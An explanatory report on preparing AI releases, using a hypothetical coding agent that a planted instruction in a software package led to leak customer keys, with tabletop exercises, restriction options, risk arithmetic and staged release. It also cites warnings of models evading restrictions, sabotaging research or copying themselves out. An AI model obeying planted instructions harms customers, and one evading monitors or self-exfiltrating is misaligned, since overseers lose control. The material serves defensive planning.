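| 09:00 | A customer reports that a stranger used one of its keys overnight. It suspects the agent but has no proof. | Head of customer support | Is this a security incident, and who takes charge? |
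| 09:30 | The logs show that the agent sent the key out. Monitoring raised no alert. | Head of engineering | Suspend the agent for this customer or for everyone, or cut only its internet access? |
| 10:30 | An engineer finds the planted instruction in a package that 400 customers use. Checking which of them lost keys will take two days. | Lawyer and press officer | Tell all 400 to cancel their keys now, or wait for the check? |
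| 13:00 | A new repair has passed 200 trials. Customers whose work has stopped want the agent back. | Product manager | Restart the agent, and on what evidence? |

The first message is deliberately vague. If participants learned from it that the agent had leaked a key, they would skip the question of who investigates an unproven complaint. If nobody has suspended the agent by 13:00, customers will have started about 11,000 more sessions, though most will not have touched the infected package. The last inject contains a trap, because the new repair has passed only 200 trials, while the earlier one passed 3,000 and still failed. A participant who remembers the earlier figure should ask what would be different this time.

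The fourth inject, in which customers ask for the agent back, needs a second version in case the participants decide at 09:30 to leave it running. In that version, the product manager has to decide whether to install the new repair while customers are working. The writer should prepare both versions, since the facilitator will have little time to invent one during the discussion.

### Keeping the attack details private

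Participants can make these decisions without seeing the exact words of the planted instruction. Ahmad and colleagues warn that revealing a little-known way around a model's safeguards can help people misuse it. The participants include lawyers, press officers and support staff, and every extra copy of a working attack could leak. The wording may no longer work on the repaired agent, but it could still work on a competitor's.

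In the scenario, participants can simply learn that somebody hid an instruction in a software package. The full record stays with the red team and the few engineers who need it for repairs. The ECB similarly requires European banks' test reports to have restricted access, a register of every copy and its recipient, and a code name in place of the bank's name. For the coding agent, the developer should protect the monitoring results as well as the instruction's wording, since an attacker would benefit from knowing that the alarm had missed 17 of 20 leaks.

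If the head of engineering proposes to block a certain type of file, the others can't judge whether that would stop the attack, because its details are kept secret. At least one person in the room should therefore have read the full finding and be able to answer such questions without describing how the attack works.

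## How is the exercise run, and what plans should it produce?

The developer of the coding agent now has a scenario and four injects, but before inviting anyone it has to decide what it wants to find out. Billy Hurley reports in IT Brew that Howard Foard, who directs exercises at the technology company Booz Allen, asks clients why they want a tabletop. A useful answer is a weakness, such as a poor crisis communication plan. Foard then wants measurable objectives, with different ones for technical staff and executives. Technical staff might follow the written procedure and note each step they had to improvise, while executives might decide whether to pay a ransom.

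For the coding agent, the technical objective could be to find out who can restrict the agent at any hour. The executives' objective could be to agree on the evidence they would need before lifting a restriction. The developer should also write down in advance what would count as success. For example, the group might have to choose a restriction within fifteen minutes of the second inject, and the person who would apply it might have to confirm that she has the permission and the account she needs. A white paper from the incident-response company CYGNVS, which Hurley cites, recommends response time as one measure. Because a tabletop exercise is a discussion, evaluators can time how long the group takes to decide on a restriction, but not how long it would take to apply.

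### Who should be in the room

Everyone who receives an inject has to attend, which here means the heads of customer support and engineering, the lawyer, the press officer and the product manager. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), would add IT and security staff to the response team, and outside experts for risks that the developer can't handle alone. The engineer on call should come too, because managers may not know what their staff have permission to do. The red team member who has read the full finding should also attend.

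The executive who can stop the release should attend in person. If the discussion shows that the company could not contain a leak, she can postpone the release immediately, and she can grant employees any authority they turn out to lack. However, employees may hesitate to admit a gap in front of her or may agree with whatever she proposes. The facilitator can reduce this risk by asking her to speak last.

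In its *Facilitator / Evaluator Handbook* (2020), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) asks the facilitator to keep the discussion on the objectives so that evaluators can collect useful data. It also suggests having someone else take notes. That advice applies whether the facilitator is an employee or an outsider.

### From the briefing to the debrief

In CISA's planner's handbook (2023), the discussion is based on an organisation's current plans and procedures, so participants should answer according to what the company can do today. If an engineer proposes using an emergency switch that the company hopes to build next year, the facilitator should rule it out and have someone record that the switch does not exist.

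The session opens with a short briefing on the red team's findings and the repairs made since then. Participants who have just heard about leaked keys could immediately guess the cause of the first inject, a customer's vague complaint about a misused key. To avoid this, the red-team member can describe several findings, including the subtle security holes and the deleted database, without revealing which one the scenario uses.

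At 09:00 in the scenario, the complaint arrives. The head of customer support says she would open a ticket, and the facilitator asks who would read it and when. She doesn't know. At 09:30, the logs show that the agent sent the key out, and the head of engineering decides to cut the agent's internet access for all customers. Customers could still use the agent on files they already have. The facilitator asks who would make the change if the same log entry appeared at three in the morning. The head of engineering names the engineer on call, who says he doesn't have permission.

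Since the repair, any change to the list of approved internet addresses has required the consent of both the head of security and the product manager. The company made that rule to keep unsafe addresses off the list and did not consider that someone might need to remove addresses quickly. Neither manager works nights, and nobody on duty is allowed to cut the agent's internet access. The participants estimate that reaching both managers could take three hours. In that time, customers would start about 8,400 sessions, or more than 200,000 after release to everyone.

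The facilitator should record the gap, announce that both managers have now agreed to the cut, and move on. If the group spends the rest of the afternoon redesigning the rule, it will never reach the later decisions. At 10:30 the lawyer wants to wait for the two-day check before warning all 400 customers who use the infected package, since most of them may have lost nothing. The engineer on call answers that a customer can replace a key in minutes, and the group decides to warn everyone. At 13:00 the product manager wants to restore internet access because the new repair has passed 200 trials. Somebody remembers that the old repair passed 3,000 trials, and the red-team member asks for a week to try different attacks.

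The debrief follows immediately, while people remember why they chose as they did. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes crisis games at the RAND Corporation that end with the facilitator asking players to reassess their first responses. In the coding-agent exercise, the head of customer support might say that she should have sent the 09:00 complaint straight to the security team. The evaluators then read out the gaps they noted, so that participants can correct mistakes before they go into a report.

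In the approach used by the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), the after-action report records strengths as well as corrections. For an AI release, the most important part of the report is a table of contingencies that staff can use during a real incident. Each entry needs a trigger, owner, action and time limit, as well as a *way back*, meaning the conditions for lifting the restriction and the person who decides whether they have been met. Without a way back, staff in a real incident would have to repeat the argument at 13:00 from the beginning, with angry customers on the phone.

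### What a developer can do besides shutting down

Participants can fill in the action column only if they know what actions are possible. O'Brien and colleagues list five types of restriction, which they call *deployment corrections*, that a developer can place on a model after release. The right-hand column shows how each type applies to the coding agent.

| Type of restriction | Examples from O'Brien and colleagues | Possible use for the coding agent |
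|---|---|---|
| On users | Block some users, or admit only approved ones | Suspend service only for customers who use the infected package |
| On frequency | Cap prompts, calls to other software, users or applications | Cap new sessions per hour while engineers read the logs |
| On capabilities or features | Filter outputs, shorten the text a model can process at once, limit its ability to act alone | Require the customer's approval for every command |
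| On uses | Forbid high-stakes applications, limit tools such as web browsing | Cut internet access |
| Shutdown | Withdraw one or more versions, power off the computers, destroy the model, ban its return until an independent review | Suspend the agent for everyone |

A developer can combine these, and the choice depends on how the harm happens. Blocking the attacker's account would do nothing here, because whoever planted the instruction never needed an account. A cap on sessions would slow the leak without stopping it.

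O'Brien and colleagues illustrate partial restriction with a hypothetical case. A company raises its hourly limit on customers' prompts, and people then use the model to build agents that run a campaign to destabilise a small country. When the company learns of this from journalists, it restores the old limit for everyone except listed safety-critical users, such as emergency services, and keeps it in place for several months while it deals with the culprits. In a second hypothetical case, attackers get past a model's filters faster than the company can repair them, so it withdraws the model completely. It considers keeping approved customers connected, but concludes that the attackers could break into their accounts.

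Companies have withdrawn models before. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta took down Galactica, a language model for science, after three days because it made things up. Few customers could have come to depend on either in that time. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will be more hesitant to withdraw a model once other businesses have built products on it, since a shutdown would break those products and might send the customers to a competitor. They recommend agreeing with customers beforehand on fallbacks, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff, and writing the right to impose restrictions into contracts. An older version would be a poor fallback for the coding agent, because without the repair it would leak keys more easily.

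All of this assumes that the developer still controls access to the model. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can run a copy, so these tools are of little or no use (Tech Policy Press, 2024). A developer planning such a release would leave most of the action column empty. Its exercise would have to concentrate on whether to publish at all and how it could help people harmed by copies it can't recall.

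The IAPS proposal is also incomplete. In one worked example, evidence that somebody has used a model to design a dangerous new pathogen leads to an emergency meeting and a decision to move everyone except safety-critical users to the previous model. The example has a trigger and an action but no owner or time limit. O'Brien and colleagues say that each developer's response plan should define who may decide, and they deliberately leave the division of authority open. That is reasonable because companies differ, but the coding-agent exercise failed on this point. Tech Policy Press likewise argues that the tools will work best with clear owners and decision-makers.

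### Three contingencies for the coding agent

The participants might leave the exercise with these three contingencies. As before, the details are invented.

| Contingency | Trigger | Owner | Action | Time limit | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut internet access | A log entry or a credible customer report suggests that the agent sent out a key | Engineer on call; after 5 minutes without an answer, the security analyst on duty | Block every outside address for all customers | 15 minutes | The head of security and the product manager restore access once the red team has spent a week on new attacks without success |
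| Warn customers | An engineer finds a planted instruction in a package that customers use | Head of customer support, or her deputy | Tell every customer using the package to cancel its keys | 1 hour | She tells each customer the result of the check within two days |
| Suspend the agent | Keys still leave after the cut, or the cut has not taken effect within 15 minutes | Duty manager; after 5 minutes without an answer, the head of engineering | Refuse new sessions; let running ones finish their current step, then stop them | 30 minutes | The executive who can stop the release approves a restart after engineers have found and repaired the cause |

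The trigger for cutting internet access is deliberately easy to meet, because a false alarm would annoy some customers, who couldn't download software for a while, but could be reversed. A customer's report has to be enough to meet the trigger, even without an automatic alert, because monitoring missed most of the red team's leaks.

Software could apply the restriction automatically when monitoring raises an alert. O'Brien and colleagues favour automatic restrictions where people would be too slow, and manual ones where the situation calls for judgement or the automatic system has missed something. The plan for the coding agent could include both. They also suggest that developers consider letting several people trigger a restriction, as at Toyota, where any worker on the production line could pull a cord to stop it. Sharing this authority makes delays due to an absent manager less likely,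 but it also means more false alarms.

The developer can fix the problem without abolishing the rule that caused it, by giving the engineer on call a switch that removes all approved addresses but can't add any. Two managers would still have to agree before the agent could reach a new address.

Suspending the agent involves a harder choice between stopping every session instantly and letting each one finish its current step. Stopping instantly would prevent a few more leaks, but it could leave customers with half-finished changes, as in the developer's reserved scenario. The executive should make this choice before release, since a duty manager woken at night is badly placed to make it.

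Of the three contingencies, cutting internet access and suspending the agent need drills. In the first drill, the engineer on call should be asked at night, without warning, to use the new switch on a test copy of the service while a colleague times him. The colleague should check open sessions as well as new ones, because a switch that affects only new sessions would let the leak continue. If the cut takes forty minutes, the developer has to improve the switch or admit that it can't meet its time limit. The second drill should test whether sessions stop cleanly. Warning customers doesn't need a full drill if the lawyer approves the wording beforehand, but somebody should check that the company can produce, within an hour, a list of everyone who uses a given package.

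Each contingency also depends on someone collecting the right information. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), which builds on the IAPS proposal, stresses that developers need thresholds and continuous logging and monitoring to support such corrections. If the coding agent's logs did not record the addresses it contacted, the 09:30 inject could not happen, and the company would still be debating whether it was responsible for the problem the customer reported.

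### Two series of AI exercises

Government agencies and research institutes have run exercises on AI emergencies, though not to prepare for a release. On 13 June 2024, CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a government-industry partnership, led what CISA called the federal government's first tabletop exercise with the private sector on AI security incidents. More than 50 AI experts from agencies and companies spent four hours at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia, working through a simulated cyber incident involving an AI-enabled system. The companies included Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024).

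CISA held a second exercise that September and in January 2025 published the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, a guide to how companies and government can voluntarily share information about AI incidents and weaknesses. The series led to a written procedure, which many exercises never do. But the procedure covers cooperation between organisations, so a developer would still have to decide for itself who may switch off a feature at night.

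RAND's exercises are closer to role-playing. *Infinite Potential* reports on seven two-hour games held between June 2025 and April 2026. Former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers played the senior members of the US National Security Council. In the scenario, China ran an information campaign that exploited Americans' anger about AI, including anger about losing jobs to it, and then physically attacked AI infrastructure. Note-takers used a standard template, which let RAND look for themes that recurred across the games.

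Players struggled to work out who was responsible quickly enough to respond, because protest, foreign influence, cyber intrusion and physical attack were hard to tell apart. They also found poor communication between federal agencies and the state and local officials who might face the trouble first. RAND recommends making clear who leads the response when a campaign crosses jurisdictions, and writing playbooks for incidents. Smith and colleagues report similar complaints from an earlier set of four games about a cyberattack by AI agents that had escaped human control. Players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or the AI agents themselves, and wished somebody had written a detailed response plan before the crisis.

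These results are informed opinions about what a government would need, and they depend on who played. In one of the four earlier games, 11 of the 12 participants were analysts and none was a current or former senior official. A developer would still benefit from running the same scenario with several groups. Players don't need to prepare for RAND's format, so a company could repeat the coding-agent exercise with the night shift and see whether they find the same gaps the managers did.

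Neither series appears to have begun from red-team findings on a model awaiting release. RAND's researchers wrote scenarios about hypothetical crises in the near future. CISA did not disclose its scenario, though one of its officials told Axios that it explored "threats we are seeing now". CISA's stated purpose was to coordinate the response of government and industry. Both series can help with running a discussion, but they are not examples of the full sequence from red teaming to tabletop exercise.

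### Common failures

Many exercises fail because nobody has decided what they are for. Brian Donohue, a security researcher whom Hurley interviewed, says that people hold a tabletop because they have heard it is a good idea, and end up playing "infosec Dungeons and Dragons" with no measurable result. Even a well-run exercise can be too broad. In *Thoughts*, a blog post about CISA's June exercise, josephtlucas praises the event but objects that "information sharing" covers too many situations to be a useful problem, and would rather ask what information each party lacks. For the coding agent, "improve our incident response" would also be too broad. The remedy is to write each objective as a question the group can answer by the end of the afternoon, such as who may cut internet access at three in the morning.

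The executive may also send a deputy who answers every inject by saying he would have to ask her. If she can't attend, the developer should postpone the exercise or have her give the deputy written authority to make the decisions, including whether to stop the release. A deputy who lacks that authority in the exercise probably won't have it in a real emergency either. O'Brien and colleagues recommend settling the chain of command in advance for times when senior people are unavailable, so her absence can at least become part of the scenario.

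Participants can stop believing a scenario that contains too many disasters. Betsy Soehren Jones, a consultant who runs exercises for energy companies, told Hurley that her injects range from a chief information officer stuck in a lift to a cyberattack during a natural disaster. The latter combination is plausible because a hostile state might well attack when a utility is weakest. If an equally dramatic coincidence has no such explanation, participants may argue about the story. A specialist who won't be taking part should read the scenario beforehand and cut anything they can't explain. If the head of engineering still objects during the exercise that the repair would have held, the facilitator can ask her to accept the premise for the afternoon, then pass her objection to the red team to test.

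The most wasteful failure comes after the exercise, when everyone agrees that the company should fix something and nobody does. "Engineering will review access permissions" gives the task to a department, so no one person is accountable for missing the deadline. Before she leaves the room, the executive should assign each correction to a named person, with a date and a way to check the result. For the missing authority to cut internet access, that check is the night-time drill. If nobody will accept the task, or the drill hasn't taken place by the planned release date, she has good reason to delay the release.

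## How is the remaining risk estimated again afterwards?

The developer of the coding agent has found a leak, repaired it and learned that nobody on duty at night could stop another one. The executive who can stop the release now needs a new estimate of the risk. She can get one by multiplying three terms:

*expected uncontained harms a month = exposure × chance that the safeguards fail × chance that the response comes too late*

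Exposure is the number of times a month the system meets the conditions for the failure. For the coding agent, this is the number of sessions in which it reads a planted instruction. Red teaming provides evidence about the safeguards, and the tabletop exercise about the response. A leak counts as contained if the company cuts the agent's internet access and the customer cancels the stolen key before anybody copies the customer's data. Both steps matter because an agent that is still online could leak the replacement key too.

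The formula counts harms without weighing them, so a leaked key and a deleted database need separate calculations.

### What 3,000 clean trials show

Nobody at the company knows how often customers' files contain planted instructions. Suppose the company assumes that 1 session in 10,000 involves such a file. That would be 200 of the 2 million sessions a month among selected customers, and 5,000 of the 50 million among the general public. At the 4 percent leak rate that the red team measured before the repair, the company could expect 8 leaks a month among selected customers and 200 a month after release to the general public.

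The agent has leaked no keys in 3,000 trials since the repair, so the company can lower its estimate of the leak rate. The *rule of three* divides 3 by the number of trials to give a rough 95 percent upper bound on the true rate, here 0.1 percent. If the agent leaked keys in a fraction *p* of sessions, the chance of seeing no leak in *n* independent sessions would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 0.1 percent and *n* at 3,000, that chance is about 5 percent, and any higher rate would make it smaller. Using this bound, the company can expect at most 0.2 leaks a month among selected customers and 5 among everyone.

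By the same rule, the 200 clean trials that the product manager relied on in the exercise give an upper bound of 1.5 percent, fifteen times the bound for the repair that had just failed in the scenario.

Medical researchers have discussed the rule since 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, and drug companies use it for side effects that no patient had during a trial. The article warns that the rule can make such a side effect seem more common than it is. The coding agent's true leak rate could likewise be far below 0.1 percent.

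### Why the true rate could be higher

The bound holds only if the trials are independent and resemble what will happen after release. Attackers will search for ways past the repair, whereas patients in a drug trial don't try to bring on side effects. If the red team had spread its 3,000 trials over 30 different attacks instead of repeating one, it would have had only 30 independent tests of whether a new attack might work. If all 30 attacks failed, the upper bound on the chance that a new one works would be about 10 percent, and even that assumes that criminals choose their attacks as the red team did.

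The repair also left the model unchanged, so the agent may still obey planted instructions in about 4 percent of sessions, with the list of approved addresses stopping the keys from getting out. In that case the list has stopped about 120 attempts, not 3,000, and the bound on its failure rate is 2.5 percent. Multiplying 4 percent by 2.5 percent gives the same 0.1 percent as before. But an attacker who finds wording that the agent obeys half the time would raise the combined bound to 1.25 percent, or more than 60 leaks a month after release to everyone. The developer can check how often the agent still obeys by having the red team count its attempts to send keys as well as the keys that got out.

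Trials may also be unrepresentative because the testers looked in the wrong place. When a study reports that a drug had no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, in how many patients and for how long. Suppose the coding agent's list of approved addresses includes a public website where programmers post comments. The agent could post a customer's key there, and testers who counted only messages to unapproved addresses would record no leak.

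Techniques also improve after testing ends. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* allows for this by treating one round of capability tests as a lower bound on what people may later get the model to do. A developer can allow for it by repeating the red teaming after release and recalculating the risk whenever a new attack is published. Running the old attack another 12,000 times would reduce the bound for everyone from 5 leaks a month to 1, but it would not measure the risk from a new attack.

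Exposure can also change. One popular package with a planted instruction might reach thousands of sessions in a day, so an average of 5 leaks a month could mean few leaks for a year and then many in a single morning. The speed of the response would matter most during such a surge.

### What the exercise changes

Before the exercise, the managers put the chance of containing a leak in time at 0.9, because they assumed that the engineer on call could cut the agent's internet access at any hour. In fact, only two managers can authorise the cut. Suppose neither is at work during half of all sessions, and the participants now put the chance of timely containment in those sessions at 0.1. If it remains 0.9 in the other half, the overall chance falls to 0.5.

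| | Selected customers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions a month | 2 million | 50 million |
| Sessions that meet a planted instruction (assumed) | 200 | 5,000 |
| Expected leaks before the repair | 8 | 200 |
| Expected leaks after the repair, at most | 0.2 | 5 |
| Uncontained leaks if the chance of containment is 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| Uncontained leaks if the chance of containment is 0.5 | 0.1 | 2.5 |

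The estimated risk is now five times as high, but the actual risk is no greater than before the exercise, because nobody has changed the model, the safeguards or the number of customers. The managers had been wrong about one term in the estimate, and a release decision made before the exercise would have relied on the wrong figure.

Even a 0.5 chance of containment may be too optimistic. Monitoring raised an alert in only 3 of the red team's 20 leaks, so the managers are relying on customers to notice most of the others. If customers noticed none of them, the chance of containment could be no higher than about 0.15, however fast the staff responded, because they can't contain a leak that nobody has noticed. The company could then expect up to 4.25 uncontained leaks per month after release to everyone. The estimate of how well the company can respond therefore also depends on the red team's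 findings.

### Why an untested plan earns no credit

The company should keep using 0.5 as the chance of containment until somebody has tried the new switch for cutting internet access within fifteen minutes. The managers may want to return to 0.9 now that they have this contingency, but their original 0.9 also relied on an unchecked belief about what the engineer could do.

A sensible plan probably reduces the risk even before it is tested, but nobody can say by how much. A company that lowers its risk estimate each time it writes a plan also has little reason to test any of them. The developer can record 0.9 as the figure it hopes to reach, next to the figure it uses for decisions.

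Estimating the remaining risk takes judgement even after a drill. If the engineer cuts access in time in ten drills out of ten, the 95 percent upper bound on his failure rate is still about 26 percent. (This uses the exact formula, because dividing 3 by the number of trials is too rough for so few trials.) The company would need 29 successes in a row to bring the bound below 10 percent, and few engineers would accept that many night-time drills. The company can learn more from the recorded times than from the number of passes. If the cut took four minutes on each of three nights, a limit of fifteen minutes looks safe, whereas three cuts of fourteen minutes would also pass but leave almost no margin.

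The company must also time the whole response, including the time before anybody gives the order to stop. OpenAI has set up a mechanism that stops a model's output in research work within 35 seconds of the order, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). In the coding-agent exercise, the company would have lost its three hours before anybody could give that order.

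### Forecasting failures that testers have not seen

A red team can learn more from its trials if it measures how close the model came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to do this. It starts from the fact that a developer tests a model on hundreds or thousands of requests, while users may send billions a day.

They first estimate, for each test request, the probability that the model gives a harmful answer. A request that the model refuses every time in a short test may still get a harmful answer once in several thousand attempts. Most of the risk comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities, so they use the ten highest to forecast how much the maximum will rise as the number of requests grows. They convert each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the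 share of requests above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score increases. They fit that line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

They tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86 percent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test sizes, they underestimated the risk from the most dangerous request 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical method. A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 2.5 leaks a month could mean anything from one every four months to 25 a month.

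Most of these tests calculated the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses the same advice worded differently. A smaller test that counted any answer containing a key term also gave accurate forecasts.

The coding agent's red team could do something similar with a few thousand different planted instructions, estimating how often the agent obeys each one. The method should be able to handle the scale of the release. Selected customers and the general public would encounter between 200 and 5,000 planted instructions a month, and Jones and colleagues made forecasts for deployments up to a thousand times larger than their tests. The main difficulty is that they assumed later requests would come from the same source as the test requests, and that attackers would not adapt to the model's answers. Neither assumption is likely to hold for a product that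 criminals want to break. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecasts with data from the live service, which would help with gradual changes in what users ask, but a new attack could still succeed before the forecasts are updated.

### Building the estimate into a safety case

Some researchers want developers to set out the whole argument for a release in a *safety case*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes arguments that a model is incapable of the harm from arguments that safeguards will prevent it. A safety case for the coding agent needs the second kind, because the red team has seen the agent leak keys.

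Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through an example for a hypothetical AI assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm. Their red team tries to get answers to a set of harmful requests and records how many hours each answer took. The developer then estimates the yearly risk as

*R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt*

where *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the damage from a successful attempt, *f(t)* describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and *p(t)* is the chance of success for somebody who spends time *t*. The safeguards work by costing attackers time. If getting past them adds 30 days to a project that would take 60 with an unrestricted assistant, a novice needs 90 days for the same chance of success, and some will give up first. The developer subtracts the risk that would exist without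 any assistant, and what is left is the risk that the release adds.

Clymer and colleagues also account for the developer's response after release. In their scenario, the developer keeps testing and has one month to correct the deployment if the estimated risk is heading for an agreed limit. They simulated the worst case, in which somebody publishes a method that defeats all the safeguards at once. With their example figures, the risk took three months to pass the limit, so a one-month response was fast enough.

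Clymer and colleagues describe the month as arbitrary and the calculation as a toy model with very uncertain inputs. They also leave harms that happen quickly as an open question, so the calculation does not cover the coding agent, because a thief can use a stolen key within minutes. The weakest part of the safety case is the claim that the developer will act within a month, which is supported only by the developer's own written policy. In a footnote, they suggest that developers practise their response in drills before release. Including the results of those drills would make the argument much stronger.

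### How OpenAI decides what risk to accept

OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the EU. The framework covers severe harms, such as a single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Before deployment, OpenAI considers how large and how probable the harm is and whether the safeguards are sufficient. If the residual risk is too high, it does not deploy the model until further measures have reduced the risk. The company decides by a "holistic judgment" of the evidence, and the framework sets no maximum probability.

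OpenAI adds safety margins to that judgement. If it can't rule out that a model has reached a dangerous level of capability, it may treat the model as though it had. It did this in August 2026 with Astra, a model it had not yet released. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and it paused any work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on 1 September, concludes from further tests that Astra had reached that level. The caution was justified in this case, but one case is not enough to tell whether the margins are generally wide enough.

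OpenAI also writes down why it considers the risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions could undermine that reasoning. For models covered by the EU's AI Act, it promises to reassess the risk if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the reasoning no longer holds. Its examples are further training that changes what the model can do, new uses or connections to other systems that increase the risk, and a serious incident. It also checks every six months whether the report on its most capable models needs an update.

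It would be useful for a developer to copy the practice of stating these conditions in advance. For the coding agent, they might include a new address on the approved list, a published attack that gets past the repair, and a failed drill. OpenAI's examples do not include a failed drill, although its general wording could cover one. At the six-monthly check, OpenAI does not consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed. Under that exception, a developer could leave its report unchanged even after learning that its chance of containing a failure was 0.5, not 0.9. OpenAI has an incident response plan, but its rule for accepting risk does not mention how quickly the company can respond.

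Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was revising its older Preparedness Framework, which remains the foundation for its approach to the most serious risks. The 2025 version, summarised in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and whether they do so is also a matter of judgement.

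### Would it be better to avoid numbers?

There are good reasons to rely on judgement. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that the science of advanced AI lacks a stable consensus and that several areas have unsolved problems, including estimating likelihood and severity and accepting risk. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can easily become as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power.

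A numerical estimate can also mislead. The figure of 2.5 uncontained leaks a month combines an assumed exposure, an upper bound and an informed guess, so it is neither a true upper bound nor a forecast. The executive may still remember it after everyone has forgotten how weak its basis was. Choosing a pessimistic value for every term doesn't solve the problem, because estimates that are too cautious may "cry wolf" and burden companies for no benefit, as Clymer and colleagues point out.

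Managers who call a risk "low" make assumptions about exposure, safeguards and response without writing them down, so nobody can correct them after an exercise. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* that without a defined limit, risk can keep rising as models become more capable and safeguards fall behind. They prefer limits expressed as probability multiplied by severity, as in other dangerous industries. American aviation rules, for example, allow less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Where severity is too hard to quantify, they accept a described scenario with a maximum probability, such as a 10 percent chance per year that a model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure.

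They also want developers to set targets for how well safeguards and other controls must work. A developer can calculate these targets from the limit it has set and the danger it has measured. If the coding agent's developer accepts at most one uncontained leak a month, and expects up to five leaks a month after release to everyone, it needs a containment chance of at least 0.8. A chance of 0.5 misses that target, even if managers describe the response as "robust".

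On balance, the case for using numbers is stronger here, provided the executive uses them mainly for comparison. If the chance of containment falls from 0.9 to 0.5, uncontained leaks become five times as frequent, whether the leak rate is 0.1 percent or 1 percent. She should also consider the range of estimates. After release to everyone, a containment chance of 0.15 gives 4.25 uncontained leaks a month, and a chance of 0.9 gives 0.5. Her limit of one falls inside that range, so better evidence about the response could change her decision. For selected customers the range is 0.17 to 0.02, well below the limit. The greater worry with them is an attacker whose instruction works half the time, which could raise the figure to 1.25 even with a containment chance of 0.5. Before admitting those customers, she would learn more from another week of red teaming than from a more precise estimate of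 the response.

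## How does the sequence fit a release in stages?

The coding agent goes first to employees, then to selected customers and then to everyone, so the executive doesn't have to decide about 50 million sessions a month all at once. Before each step, she can ask the red team and the response staff for new evidence. Experience with one group also helps her decide about the next, provided the developer knows what to look for and can still take back what it has released.

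### From bigger models to wider access

GPT-2, a program that continues any text it is given, was the first AI model to have a well-known staged release. OpenAI published successively larger versions over nine months in 2019. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that the intervals left time to analyse risks and benefits.

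When OpenAI released the largest version that November, it published its reasons. In a survey by Cornell University, people gave the largest version's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for a version half the size, and this small difference made OpenAI more inclined to release it. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could train the model further to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95 percent of the model's text, which the company thought too low to rely on alone. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

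That last point was weak support for moving to the next stage, because each stage released a more capable model. OpenAI expected more misuse if such models became more reliable and coherent, so a few months with little sign of misuse of a small version were poor evidence about a larger one. OpenAI also let people download each version, so it could delay the next release but couldn't withdraw a version that people already had.

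A developer that keeps a model on its own computers can widen access to it and narrow it again. In 2026 OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited group of users first, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. A developer can also add tools and powers in stages. The coding agent might at first only suggest changes, then make them with the customer's approval, and later run commands alone. The developer may never give some powers to everyone. OpenAI reserves stronger cyber-defence capabilities for vetted specialists in a programme called Daybreak, according to 日本時事新聞.

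### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes how the company handles its most advanced models from training to public release. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. The table follows the account in 日本時事新聞.

| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protections | Checks before the next stage |
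|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in an environment cut off from the internet | Isolation and monitoring | Tests of whether the model evades restrictions and how easily staff can monitor it |
| Internal use | Employees, for real work, with access to the internet, Slack and the company's source code | Training the model to behave as intended, filters, monitoring | Further safety tests, automated attacks, a review of alerts from internal use and, for the most capable models, outside testing |
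| External use | Customers and the public | The model's training, filters, investigation of suspicious accounts | |

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group may examine release decisions. It recommends safeguards, which the company's leaders can approve or reject, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

OpenAI considers the move to internal use a major change in risk, because a mistake can now affect the systems the company runs on. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, had similarly warned in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that tests before public release do nothing to catch a model that misbehaves during training or internal use, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company.

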